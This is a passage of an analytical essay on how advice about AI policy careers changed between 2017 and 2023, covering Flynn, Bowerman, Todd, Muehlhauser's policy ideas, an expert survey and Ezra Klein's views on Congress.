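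The article also gives more practical advice than Brundage's guide did on how to avoid doing harm. It generally recommends spending one to three years in an area before leading risky projects, and longer in especially complicated areas, except in emergencies such as COVID-19. It also advises people to consult informed people in the field before acting, and to stop if a significant minority of them expect the project to do significant harm, but not if they merely think it useless.

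How strict this rule is depends on what counts as a significant minority. Suppose again that ten people each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a good proposal for a harmful one. If two objectors are enough to stop a proposal, the group loses 26% of its good proposals. If it takes three, the group loses 7%. A group that prevents much larger losses can tolerate these. But these figures depend on people being right nine times out of ten, and Flynn argued that nobody in AI policy was close to that.

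Wiblin and Lempel also foresaw that the people most likely to heed the warnings would be the cautious ones who needed them least. The unilateralist's curse makes this problem worse, because the most optimistic person in the group determines whether a bad proposal goes ahead, and that person is the least likely to be deterred by an article about risk. If the warnings deter only the careful people in a field, bad proposals will be nearly as common as before and good ones much rarer.

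### What waiting could cost

Several of Flynn's readers argued for moving sooner. The most thorough argument came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of policymaking. He agreed with much of the post but thought that delay could do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation. He noted that China had released a national AI strategy that summer, a Washington think tank had opened a programme on AI, and officials who had paid little attention to AlphaGo had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI's strategic importance. If people who worried about advanced AI stayed silent, he argued, others would write less considered policy and gain influence by doing so.

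This objection rests on Flynn's own premise. If laws are hard to reverse, so are other people's bad laws. The commenter also saw advantages in going first. Officials who first heard of AI as a safety problem might think about it differently from those who first heard of it as a military asset. A public proposal attracts criticism that improves it, and mistakes made early are likely to do less harm than the same mistakes made later. He did not call for immediate action, but asked how much uncertainty people should be willing to accept.

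Whether it is better to act now or wait depends on how likely people are to choose well today and how likely the question is to stay open. Suppose a good rule is worth +1 and a bad one −1. If people have a 70% chance of choosing well today, acting now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If a few years of research would raise the chance to 90%, acting later is worth 0.8, but only if nobody else has settled the question by then. If a settled question counts as zero, waiting is better when there is more than an even chance that the question will still be open. If people have only a 50% chance of choosing well today, acting now is worth nothing on average, so waiting is better if there is any chance the question will stay open. Flynn thought the guesses of 2017 were little better than chance, while his critic thought the questions were being settled quickly. If both were right, the prospects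 were poor whether people acted or waited.

Some readers also doubted that disentanglement research would improve the guesses. One asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear. He compared foreseeing every pitfall of a policy to foreseeing every pitfall of an AI design, and thought it might be better to start trying things and learn from the results. He added that in some areas the time for effective action might be only one to five years. Another reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, the missing knowledge may come from working in them, even on minor issues. This argument supports much the same careers as Flynn recommended, but it also gives a reason not to postpone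 practical policy work, since that work would be a source of strategic knowledge.

Some people who had commented on drafts also disagreed with Flynn, by his account mainly about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much answering them would help. Jade Leung pointed out that his scheme went straight from strategy to implementing policy, leaving out research comparing the laws and other mechanisms that could carry out a strategy. Such research doesn't commit anyone to lobbying, and it could have gone ahead in 2017 for several rival strategies at once, so that a proposal would be ready whichever was chosen.

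Like Brundage, Flynn gave no clear way to tell when the wait was over. He told people to hold back until the strategic picture was clear and then push for whatever would bring the best outcome. He did say that good disentanglement is easy to recognise once someone has done it, but recognising one good piece of research would not tell a junior official whether the field as a whole knew enough to support a bill. She would probably look to the community's consensus, and if that required nearly everyone to feel ready, the most hesitant members would have something close to a veto.

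The lack of a signal is more serious because Flynn's window is narrow. People who have spent years in training without pressing for a measure would have to draft bills, find sponsors and build coalitions for the first time, within months. If they waited for certainty, the window might close before they agreed it was open. Flynn's advice to get into government early reduces this danger, since officials practise these skills on other subjects. He could have reduced it further by saying which partial results would justify which modest proposals.

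The post is now marked “No longer endorsed” at the top, with no explanation from Flynn. About three years after he wrote it, a reader asked whether the bottleneck had eased and whether there was more room for people to work on policy, but the thread shows no reply. According to CSET's staff profile, *Carrick Flynn*, he later became the founding assistant director of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, where he worked on AI policy and on national security and technology law.

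## Building expertise in government and think tanks, 2019 to 2022

Flynn told people to get into the US federal government but said little about how to do it or how likely they were to reach an influential post. Niel Bowerman addressed both questions in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, which 80,000 Hours published on 31 January 2019. Bowerman had a doctorate in physics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. He had been assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute and a climate science adviser to the president's office in the Maldives.

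The article drew on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several academics and nonprofit staff who had advised the government. 80,000 Hours listed them in its forum announcement, along with researchers at AI companies and experts at foundations. The interviews gave the article evidence from people who did the work it recommended, which the 2017 guide had mostly lacked. But the list includes nobody who had tried a government career and given it up, who might have been less encouraging. Bowerman's acknowledgements also name Brundage, Dafoe, Flynn, Garfinkel and Leung, so the article is not an independent check on their views.

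### The case for Washington

In 2019 Bowerman argued that the US government would probably play a key role in how people develop and use advanced AI. Governments could help cause or prevent the kind of race between developers that Brundage feared. Bowerman thought things were more likely to go well if the government employed more thoughtful people who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects, and few such people seemed to work there already. He wrote in the original text, in a passage that Giving Compass reprinted, that he had seen little sign of governments engaging with the more speculative, long-term risks.

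The rest of his reasoning is available only in the July 2023 text, which may differ from the original. He adds that a race can start from a misunderstanding. Ben Buchanan, who commented on the article, pointed out that a country that decides not to race must also convince its rivals of this, which is hard. Diplomats and intelligence officers could help. But Bowerman, like Brundage, accepted that some kinds of government involvement could make a race worse.

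He also argued that one official could make a difference, because elected politicians are generalists who rely on specialists to inform their priorities as well as to carry them out. Most of the mid-level and senior employees he asked could name something large they had achieved, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours had not been able to check these stories, and people tend to overrate their own part in a joint decision. The employees also said they were seldom responsible for remarkably good policies. More often, they thought they had done good by stopping policies that would have been unintentionally harmful.

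If that is right, it weakens one argument for waiting. Brundage had ranked advocacy below research because there were few good proposals to promote. But an official can stop a badly drafted rule without a proposal of her own, so a shortage of proposals is a better reason to delay a campaign than to stay out of government. She would still need to recognise a bad rule, and Flynn had doubted that ordinary political instincts were a reliable guide to advanced AI.

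### Twenty senior posts and two hundred entrants

The 2019 summary claimed that there was room for hundreds of people, and the 2023 text contains the estimate behind a claim of this size. Bowerman expected at least 20 senior offices to be involved in decisions about advanced AI, and he wanted at least that many senior people who knew the subject. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the number of entrants required is

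20 ÷ 0.10 = 200.

If the entrants' chances are independent, 200 entrants will produce 20 senior people on average, with a nearly even chance of fewer. A 90% chance of at least 20 would require about 260 entrants.

A larger difficulty is that these people need to hold their posts at the same time. Bowerman calculated that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of her career in the Senior Executive Service (SES), the roughly 7,000 officials who rank just below political appointees. At that rate, about 12 of the 200 would be in the SES in a typical year. But he did not show the calculation, and his own headcounts of 7,000 posts and 370,000 Washington employees suggest a share of only about 2%. In that case, only about 4 of the 200 would hold such posts at once, and filling 20 offices at the same time would take around 1,000 entrants. If the entrants all started within a few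 years of each other, more of them would hold such posts at the peak of their careers and fewer before it.

These are averages for ordinary federal employees. Bowerman thought 80,000 Hours readers had better prospects, particularly if they had been to a leading law or policy school. But he noted that very few of the 4,000 or so political appointments involved AI, so someone could reach a senior position that had little to do with it. His figure of 200 is best read as a rough indication that the field could use many more people than it had. He accepted that each extra person would add less as the field grew, and that the path might eventually stop being a top option, but he thought that was a long way off.

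### Dividing the federal budget

To illustrate how much spending a senior official might influence, Bowerman divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level. He gave the budget as $1.2 trillion, but the results in his table fit a budget of $1.7 trillion.

| Group | Number of people | Published budget per person | Result with $1.2 trillion | Result with $1.7 trillion |
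|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million | $425 million |

According to a footnote, the budget had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, after the article first appeared. Someone probably recalculated the table for the 2023 revision and left the old total in the text. If the headcounts were the same in 2019, the original figures would have been about 30% lower. This makes little difference to the argument, which depends only on the rough size of the numbers.

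The government spends a great deal of money per senior official, but the averages do not measure how much any of those officials controls. Every row divides up the same budget, so a dollar counted in an appointee's $425 million is also counted in the share of the civil servants below her. Bowerman called the figures more of an upper bound on average influence. He guessed that the method greatly overstated the influence of junior staff and understated that of senior staff.

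An entrant adds even less, because someone else would otherwise have had the job. Suppose an official nominally responsible for $142 million a year can redirect 2% of it, or about $2.8 million, and her most likely replacement would have made half the same choices. She therefore improves the use of about $1.4 million a year, which is still more than most donors could give. Bowerman made a similar comparison with earning to give, arguing that people compete harder for money of their own than for influence over a public budget, so a government job should carry influence over more money.

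The table is of limited use for AI policy. An agreement between states to avoid a race might cost very little, and Bowerman thought much of an official's influence had nothing to do with spending.

### Why most entrants would achieve little

The 2019 summary warned that someone on this path might have little social impact over their career. In the 2023 text, Bowerman called this the median outcome, which means at least half of entrants should expect it. He still recommended the path because the few who succeeded might do an enormous amount of good.

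To be one of them, an entrant would have to be in the right place at the right time, with the foresight and expertise to act well. AI would also have to have major dangers or benefits, the coordination problems would have to be solvable but not so easy that they solved themselves, and there would have to be critical junctures, when a decision sets a lasting course. Bowerman thought these conditions were unlikely to all be met.

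Three of the five conditions are about the world, so they hold or fail for every entrant at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has an even chance and that they are independent. A single entrant then has a 1 in 32 chance of a large impact, and 200 entrants would produce about six successes on average. But there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the three shared conditions fails, in which case none of the 200 achieves much. If all three hold, about 50 of them have a large impact. Recruiting more people increases the number of successes if the shared conditions hold, but does not make those conditions more likely to hold.

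Bowerman found mixed evidence on whether states could coordinate. After about three decades of climate talks, only a handful of countries had legally binding goals to cut emissions, and global carbon emissions were still rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, led to sharp cuts in gases that damage the ozone layer, but those gases were far cheaper to replace. He thought AI might be easier to deal with than the climate if only a few states or companies could build the most advanced systems, but harder if being ahead brought large rewards.

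He was also unsure whether anyone could influence a critical juncture. Garfinkel suggested possible junctures, including a war partly caused by tension over AI and a brief opportunity to build a better-coordinated international order. Bowerman considered the industrial revolution a plausible historical example, but thought a clever, motivated person living through it might well have struggled to make it go better.

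A community can accept a gamble like this more easily than one person can, because it can count the total good its members do, while each member has only one career. Bowerman told readers that the path might be a poor fit if a high chance of failure would demotivate them. They would have some alternatives if it didn't work out, since the same jobs could lead to work on pandemics or on preventing war between great powers.

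### Routes into government

Bowerman wanted readers to end up in senior posts in the federal government or Congress. He expected political appointees to have the most influence on AI policy. The president, the vice-president and agency heads choose them, often from industry, universities or think tanks, so an outsider can enter near the top. Members of the Senior Executive Service have more often worked their way up within government. Serving one party's administration can make it hard to work for the other's, so he advised readers to think carefully before declaring an allegiance.

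Fellowships suited people who had expertise but no government experience, because they came with a job in government. Bowerman recommended the AAAS fellowship, which Brundage had already mentioned, as well as the Presidential Management Fellows programme for people who had recently earned advanced degrees and TechCongress for mid-career technology professionals.

A reader who preferred Congress could begin as an intern or a junior aide to a lawmaker, then try to join a committee's staff, where jobs are harder to get but carry more influence on legislation. Bowerman generally preferred this route to a graduate-entry job in a federal agency because he thought staffers learned more and made better contacts. He advised against entry-level agency jobs because rising from them is very difficult. A law degree or a relevant master's would let people start higher. He favoured Yale and Harvard for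 law, the top six policy schools for public policy, security studies or international relations, and the top ten computer science departments for machine learning.

People with technical skills could become contractors at a government research agency such as DARPA, which funds research for the Pentagon. Contractors commonly become programme managers, who often oversee more than $10 million of research a year. Bowerman also ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above a similar post in Washington, at least to begin with.

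People with government experience often advised him to find an official who was rising quickly, win her trust and become indispensable to her. The officials he interviewed thought this could bring influence faster than almost any other route, but the approach depends on one person, who may be out of office after the next election.

Bowerman had also spent 2018 as 80,000 Hours' specialist adviser on AI policy careers, a role meant to test whether someone who knew one field well could help experienced people more than a generalist could. In notes to its annual review for that year, 80,000 Hours reported that he had surveyed 134 people in the community about what kept them from entering AI policy. The top obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. Bowerman's article addressed the first. 80,000 Hours considered a scholarship, which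 might have helped with the other two, but gave it low priority. By the end of 2018 Bowerman had advised only 46 people, and the organisation thought it was too early to tell whether specialist advice worked better.

### Credentials, discretion and reputation

Credentials mattered partly because Washington's policy world is so large that people often have to make snap judgements about strangers. Bowerman thought people there relied on conventional credentials perhaps more than people in other industries did. One person told him that when officials learned a colleague had attended Yale Law School, they sometimes joked awkwardly that she would probably be their boss one day.

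80,000 Hours had not collected data on who gets into the SES, but it had estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to enter Congress had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. These figures do not show how much the degree itself helps, because those law schools select able and ambitious people. Bowerman's advice to get a prestigious master's may have been right, but a reader who followed it could not count on the same odds. 80,000 Hours still recommends policy and law degrees for government work, but now adds that work in industry or technical research is often worth more than a generic policy background.

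Discretion mattered because many of the jobs involve secrets. Many national security posts require a clearance, which can be harder to get for people with recent drug use, dual citizenship or a large number of close foreign friends. Bowerman told readers to keep records of their foreign travel and past addresses, and to get into the habit of remembering where each piece of confidential information came from and who was allowed to hear it. AI companies would also have to trust an official before confiding in her. He suggested that people who would not wear a suit every day might be better off in another career.

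Bowerman also warned that if people associated an official with a niche community such as effective altruism, her misconduct could damage the whole community's reputation and hurt other members who wanted to work with the government. This risk grows with the number of entrants. If each of 200 entrants has a 1% chance of causing a scandal during her career, the chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. His main advice for avoiding this harm was to be thoughtful and honest. He wrote that scheming of any sort could be harmful and that readers should not act out of loyalty to a group.

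This caution probably made entrants less outspoken. An official who needs a security clearance, the goodwill of both parties and the trust of AI companies has good reason not to say publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. Promotion is unlikely to weaken that reason, because senior officials have more to lose.

### The short review of 2021

Todd's short career review turned the preference for learning first into a general instruction. He told entrants to spend their first few years studying the issues, learning how government works, meeting key people and doing research, “rather than pushing for a specific proposal”. He explained that it was easy to make things worse by accident and referred readers to the unilateralist's curse.

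The wording was current around December 2021, but parts of the text look older. Todd calls the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) a new think tank, as 80,000 Hours had in the annual review it released in 2019. So 80,000 Hours may have reassessed the field in 2021 and decided that newcomers should still hold back, or it may have reused earlier advice.

Todd estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people were doing full-time research on technical AI safety, and that only a handful were working on strategy, or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. He considered the technical and non-technical work equally important, so he thought the non-technical work needed people more. His figure of "a handful" may have been out of date or very strict, since the Centre for the Governance of AI alone had five full-time researchers in 2018, by its own account.

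Research jobs were hard to get despite the shortage of researchers. Todd wrote that, until recently, a newcomer had needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field relatively quickly. Some organisations had begun to hire junior staff, but he expected competition to remain strong. Policy posts, by contrast, could absorb hundreds of people. He advised those who could not find a research job to keep building expertise until the field was more developed, or to focus on policy posts.

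This advice sent most people where there was room for them, but the bottleneck Flynn had described was still in research. Todd agreed that nobody had formalised the key questions and that the field still needed disentanglement research. A few dozen researchers at most would therefore have to work out what hundreds of officials should eventually do. If the research came late, the officials would be in their jobs without any agreed policies to promote. Like Brundage and Flynn before him, Todd did not say what research result would show that it was time for them to act.

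Few entrants could have followed his instruction strictly. The first jobs he suggested included working for a politician and joining a campaign, and people in those jobs constantly push for specific proposals, though usually someone else's. The instruction makes more sense as advice to save one's own ideas about advanced AI for later.

Some people thought the field had changed well before 2021. 80,000 Hours recorded the interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. In it, Amanda Askell of OpenAI described a shift from identifying problems towards finding solutions and mechanisms. Brundage, by then her colleague, called the distinction between short-term and long-term policy “super overblown” and admitted that he had helped spread it through his 80,000 Hours guide. He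 now thought that both kinds of concern plausibly involved the same actors and perhaps the same steps, such as connecting AI companies with each other. Todd still kept the distinction, and contrasted neglected work on far more powerful AI with existing work on matters like self-driving cars.

### Think tanks as training grounds

Working at a think tank lets a researcher publish under her own name and get to know officials before trying to join them. Bowerman thought people who rose through think tanks or universities could move into political appointments and skip much of the civil service ladder, although he warned this route was extremely competitive.

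CSET publishes nonpartisan analysis of security and technology. Many officials who had no interest in superintelligence still needed to understand what AI meant for national security, so a CSET analyst could earn their trust by doing work they already wanted. Todd gave the example of Helen Toner, who had worked in consulting, then as a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy, and had moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China before she helped to build CSET. 80,000 Hours interviewed her soon after CSET was founded and, in the podcast's introduction, described CSET's purpose as helping policymakers prepare for disruptive technical changes that might threaten international peace.

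The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked more directly on long-term questions. Anderljung, its head of operations and policy engagement, wrote in *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* that its approach was to research important and neglected issues and advise decision-makers on the results. In 2018 its researchers produced more than ten pieces of work on subjects such as the malicious use of AI and when machines might outperform people. GovAI has since said that its founding premise was speculative at the time, and its Oxford affiliation probably helped persuade people to take such work seriously.

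People could rise quickly in organisations this small. Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, graduated in 2016, and was GovAI's acting director by late 2021. 80,000 Hours also described Cullen, a Harvard law student who had been considering corporate law when one of its advisers suggested AI policy. The adviser's introductions led to an internship at GovAI and then a job offer. Michael Page, a former lawyer, became a policy adviser at OpenAI and then a research fellow at CSET. 80,000 Hours chose these people as examples of its success, so their careers don't show what a typical reader could expect.

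Newcomers could build some standing without a policy job, and without promoting any particular law, by writing about AI policy. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in the 2019 interview that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. Political staff in every country he visited had told him they needed more to read about AI. He advised people to start newsletters on one narrow area of AI policy, which would sharpen their thinking and help them make friends among the people they hoped to work with.

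### China specialists

80,000 Hours treated expertise on China as a separate priority path. It had already published a write-up when *EA Newsletter March 6, 2018* (2018) announced the new career path, almost a year before Bowerman's article appeared. In the original version of that article, Bowerman recommended becoming a China specialist focused on AI because China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

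His argument about races gives another reason. If mistaken beliefs about a rival can start a race, American officials need people who can tell them what Chinese officials intend, and a specialist may also be able to explain American intentions to Chinese officials. Todd suggested working at Chinese think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where researchers could write recommendations for the Chinese government or write for the public.

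People whose nationality would bar them from many American posts could also follow this path. A reader of the 2019 announcement asked about doing similar work in the European Union and was told that it would probably be valuable, but that few of the leading AI companies were based there and that British citizens might do better to work on British policy.

Americans faced a harder choice. Someone who lived in Beijing for several years and made close friends there would understand China better than most officials in Washington, but might also have more trouble getting a security clearance. Anyone planning a career in national security needed to consider this before going.

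80,000 Hours asked six advisers in 2020 which careers people undervalued. The resulting list, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), included specialising in Russia, India or another potentially powerful country. Such a specialist could spend years learning a language and a political system without first deciding which AI policies to support.

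## Why concrete policy work seemed urgent by mid-2023

In late 2021, 80,000 Hours still advised newcomers to AI policy to spend their first years learning rather than pushing for a specific proposal. By June 2023 it had published a new career review. In the condensed version, it explained that interest in regulating AI had grown since the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It added that people were also talking more about catastrophic risks from AI that nobody could control, which might create opportunities for policies to reduce those risks.

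OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people were soon using products built on systems like it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Many forecasters had also come to expect advanced AI sooner.

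Brundage had warned in 2017 that sensational talk could lead serious people to dismiss the field. After 30 May, an official who mentioned extinction could point out that the heads of three leading AI companies had done so already. The public was fairly receptive too. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% did not. Some of those who disagreed thought other threats were more pressing. Agreeing with a sentence in a poll takes little effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how much voters cared. But 80,000 Hours had apparently expected less concern, since it titled a post about another poll that spring *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*.

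This attention was a problem for an organisation that favours neglected causes. 80,000 Hours accepted that AI might now seem less neglected, but argued that policy work was more likely to succeed because policymakers had become more open to regulation. It also doubted that the new attention would go to the most important risks. It did not estimate how these effects compared. For example, if three times as many people work on a problem and the value of adding one more falls in proportion, the work must become three times as tractable to keep the case for joining as strong as before.

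### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In 2017 Flynn argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that much concrete policy work had to wait for research on strategy. The best evidence that this had changed came from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April 2023. Two years earlier he had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, but he now tentatively favoured all twelve ideas on his list. The ideas came from other people, and experts had begun to draft the details of most of them.

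Several of the ideas depend on computing hardware. Training the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes a large number of advanced chips. Muehlhauser suggested that the government track every chip above a certain capability and require one licence to bring many of them together and another to develop a frontier model. The government could then see who was able to build dangerous systems, and could require those developers to guard their models against theft and let an independent auditor test them. If it licensed models but did not track chips, a developer could secretly train a model on undeclared hardware.

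Chips could also have built-in security features that let regulators check compliance or shut the chips down remotely in an emergency. One objection is that this amounts to surveillance of computing and might drive some developers underground. Another of his ideas, incident reporting, is much less intrusive. Developers would have to tell a regulator about certain harms and near misses, as airlines do, and the regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. This would be useful even to people who thought it too early for licences, because it would produce evidence about which dangers were real.

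Flynn had listed several questions in 2017 that he thought nobody could yet answer. Muehlhauser had at least a partial view on most of them.

| Question Flynn left open in 2017 | Muehlhauser's position in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Should developers be strictly liable for accidents? | Clarify their liability for concrete harms, including those due to negligent security; he did not say whether it should be strict |
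| Could antitrust law do harm? | Create a narrow exemption so that developers can work together on safety and security |
| Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? | Tighter rules on training data might buy time, but he had not made them a priority |
| Should there be a national AI lab? | No view on a lab, but he guessed that a national research cloud, which would give researchers shared computing power, would be unhelpful |

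Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas are more definite than anything Flynn had offered, but he wrote that none had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to be harmful, and that to his knowledge none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He also said that the post should not convince anyone.

He also gave an example that supports Flynn's caution. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured government subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By April 2023, he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. Someone who spent 2022 lobbying for those subsidies on his advice would have promoted a policy he no longer supported.

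Muehlhauser was also on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies that would need a licence, though he held no shares and took no pay. His board seat is a reason to check his arguments for licensing carefully, since established companies can afford to comply with rules that would stop a small competitor.

The ideas spread quickly. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted them in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). By July there were so many similar lists that someone had compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, and the compiler admitted they hadn't read all the sources on it. Proposals were more plentiful than when Brundage ranked advocacy below research, but few had been through the kind of review that would show which were good.

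### What the experts agreed on

80,000 Hours also cited a survey as a sign that people in the field might be coming to agree on some ideas. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and received 51 replies, a response rate of 55.4%. Each respondent rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

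On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given practice and 4.6% disagreed. For each of seven practices, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed. These included assessing risks before releasing a powerful model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits. Even if everyone who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of the 92 people invited would still have supported each of the seven.

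The researchers' choice of whom to invite is therefore a bigger concern than who replied. Schuett and colleagues, who worked at GovAI, acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. The respondents who agreed to be named include Dafoe, Ord, Muehlhauser and his colleague Holden Karnofsky, so the survey is not independent of Muehlhauser's list. Together, the survey and the list show that one small community had begun to agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement among people who did not know each other.

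The wording of the statements probably also helped produce agreement. Some described things companies already did or planned to do, and none specified a date or a method. The researchers suspected that people would have agreed less with more exact statements. Legislators have to specify which models a law covers, who may audit them and what happens to a model that fails. At a workshop the researchers held on 5 May, participants said the field still lacked agreed criteria for audits.

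The survey was also about what companies should do, not what the law should require of them. Support was weaker for practices involving governments. Registering large training runs with a government, the practice closest to Muehlhauser's licence, scored 1.1, compared with 1.9 for risk assessment before release. Company staff, about half the sample, supported the list as a whole more than academics did, but they averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, while academics averaged 1.5. That gap was not statistically significant, as only 13 academics took part, but it is consistent with company staff preferring voluntary measures to official oversight.

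### Washington takes an interest

Politicians were meanwhile starting to ask for ideas. When 80,000 Hours revised its article on US policy careers in July, it added quotations from two of them. On 21 June Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had launched his SAFE Innovation Framework and warned that “we cannot be ostriches” about AI. On 21 July President Biden said managing the risk would take “some new laws, regulations, and oversight”. The British government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to advance safety research, and 80,000 Hours thought British action might encourage American officials to do something similar.

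In its August newsletter post *What recent events mean for AI governance career paths* (2023), 80,000 Hours also cited a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal voiced concern about an out-of-control AI system and called for a regulatory agency, as well as the voluntary safety commitments the White House had secured from leading AI companies. Biden's remarks and the hearing came too late to have prompted the June career review, but they seemed to support its reading of events.

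Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had lived in Washington for 14 years, was less impressed. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released on 24 July, he described Schumer's plan as a framework for discussing a regulatory framework. He thought Schumer, like policymakers in general, worried more about harming innovation than about neglecting safety.

Klein told Wiblin that Congress mostly does nothing about an issue until a crisis forces it to act, and then uses whatever ideas are available. He said it will use a proposal only if it is already public and comes from someone lawmakers know and trust. This is why, he said, think tanks write reports that hardly anyone reads. A report may have only seven readers, but five of them may be congressional staffers who have to work on the issue. In his experience, about seven people matter on any given subject, and anyone who wants to influence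 policy has to find out who they are and whom they listen to.

He thought people worried about AI risk had neglected this side of politics. When he asked friends who feared that AI might kill everyone about Schumer's speech or Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI, they had not read the speech or heard of Lieu. When he asked Wiblin whose proposals in Congress he liked best, Wiblin said he did not follow American politics closely enough to know. Officials therefore relied on the people building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

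Klein did not think fixing this would take a large movement. A cryptocurrency nonprofit with perhaps a dozen staff had spent years getting to know people in Washington, and when Congress began to fight over crypto, they began calling it. He wanted people who feared AI to set up similar offices. He thought too many of them preferred to stay in San Francisco, where the work was more exciting, and some were building the systems they feared.

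This was one journalist's impression, drawn largely from his own acquaintances. He praised CSET, which had received money from effective altruists, as an exception, and wrongly said Schumer had chosen it for his speech. Wiblin later inserted a correction saying that Schumer had spoken at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a different think tank, so the speech is no evidence that funding CSET had been effective.

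Wiblin largely accepted the criticism, though. He said that until recently most people in the field had expected little interest from mainstream politics, and that this now looked like “a massive blunder”. 80,000 Hours had only partly made that mistake, since it had recommended government careers for six years by then. But Todd's review had encouraged entrants to keep their ideas about advanced AI to themselves, and those who did would have had less reason to get to know the staffers who might later draft a bill on it.

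Klein also assessed several kinds of regulation, some of which overlap with Muehlhauser's ideas. He thought Congress would be wary of licences because they could give a few large companies a government-protected monopoly. He liked independent audits in principle, but doubted that auditors understood the models well enough, and feared that a pass would give false reassurance. He was more positive about public money for safety research and about holding developers liable for harms they could have foreseen. He didn't think anyone could win a political fight for a pause. He said it would be easier to require developers to meet a standard before releasing a product, and that a strict enough standard would slow them down anyway. A researcher at Oxford, working alone, could not easily have made these judgements about what Congress will accept.

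### Whether the moment would pass

The case for acting in 2023 rested partly on the claim that good proposals now existed and partly on the claim that officials' interest in them would not last. If officials were going to stay interested for a decade, it would make sense to spend a few more years on the proposals. There would also be little to gain by rushing out poor proposals just because officials were about to lose interest.

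80,000 Hours made only a modest claim for the proposals, writing in its June review that “there's no roadmap here” and that few concrete, public proposals were ready for adoption. Several experts had warned it that much of the research on AI governance might prove useless. So Flynn's objection still had some force, but the problem had changed. In 2017 people did not know which direction to push in, whereas by 2023 many did but lacked detailed drafts. Lawyers, engineers and congressional staff can write those drafts and find their flaws by showing them to the people who would have to vote on them or comply with them. Waiting for better theory would not have produced many drafts or much of this feedback.

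The evidence that the opportunity for AI policy would pass was mixed. Klein thought attention had already faded since the spring because no later release had been as striking as GPT-4. But he expected it to return when an AI system caused a serious accident, so there would be other opportunities. He also warned that heated public argument can make it harder to pass a law. He advised using the time to build institutions, relationships and credible proposals, which is urgent work but does not require pushing a bill through immediately.

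Official interest lasted longer than he had feared. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* records that the Biden administration issued a wide-ranging executive order on AI in October 2023, and that four senators hosted nine forums on AI late that year. In *New opportunities are opening up in AI governance*, published in November 2023, 80,000 Hours called the progress so far preliminary but promising. In its August 2024 *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, it expressed surprise at how much governments had done in a short time, including passing the EU AI Act.

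However, attention can outlast the chance to influence a particular rule. Suppose again that a good rule is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and that a few more years of research would give people a 90% chance of choosing well. If their chance today is 60%, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 25% chance that the question will still be open. If it is already 80%, that threshold rises to 75%. So even a moderate improvement in the proposals between 2017 and 2023 could have been enough to justify acting, even if the opportunity was expected to last just as long as before.

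Few people could act on this. A student who started training after reading the June career review would have been far from ready when the executive order came out in October. The people best able to act were already working in Washington, and some had gone there because 80,000 Hours had told them to prepare.

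## What the 2023 guides changed and what they kept

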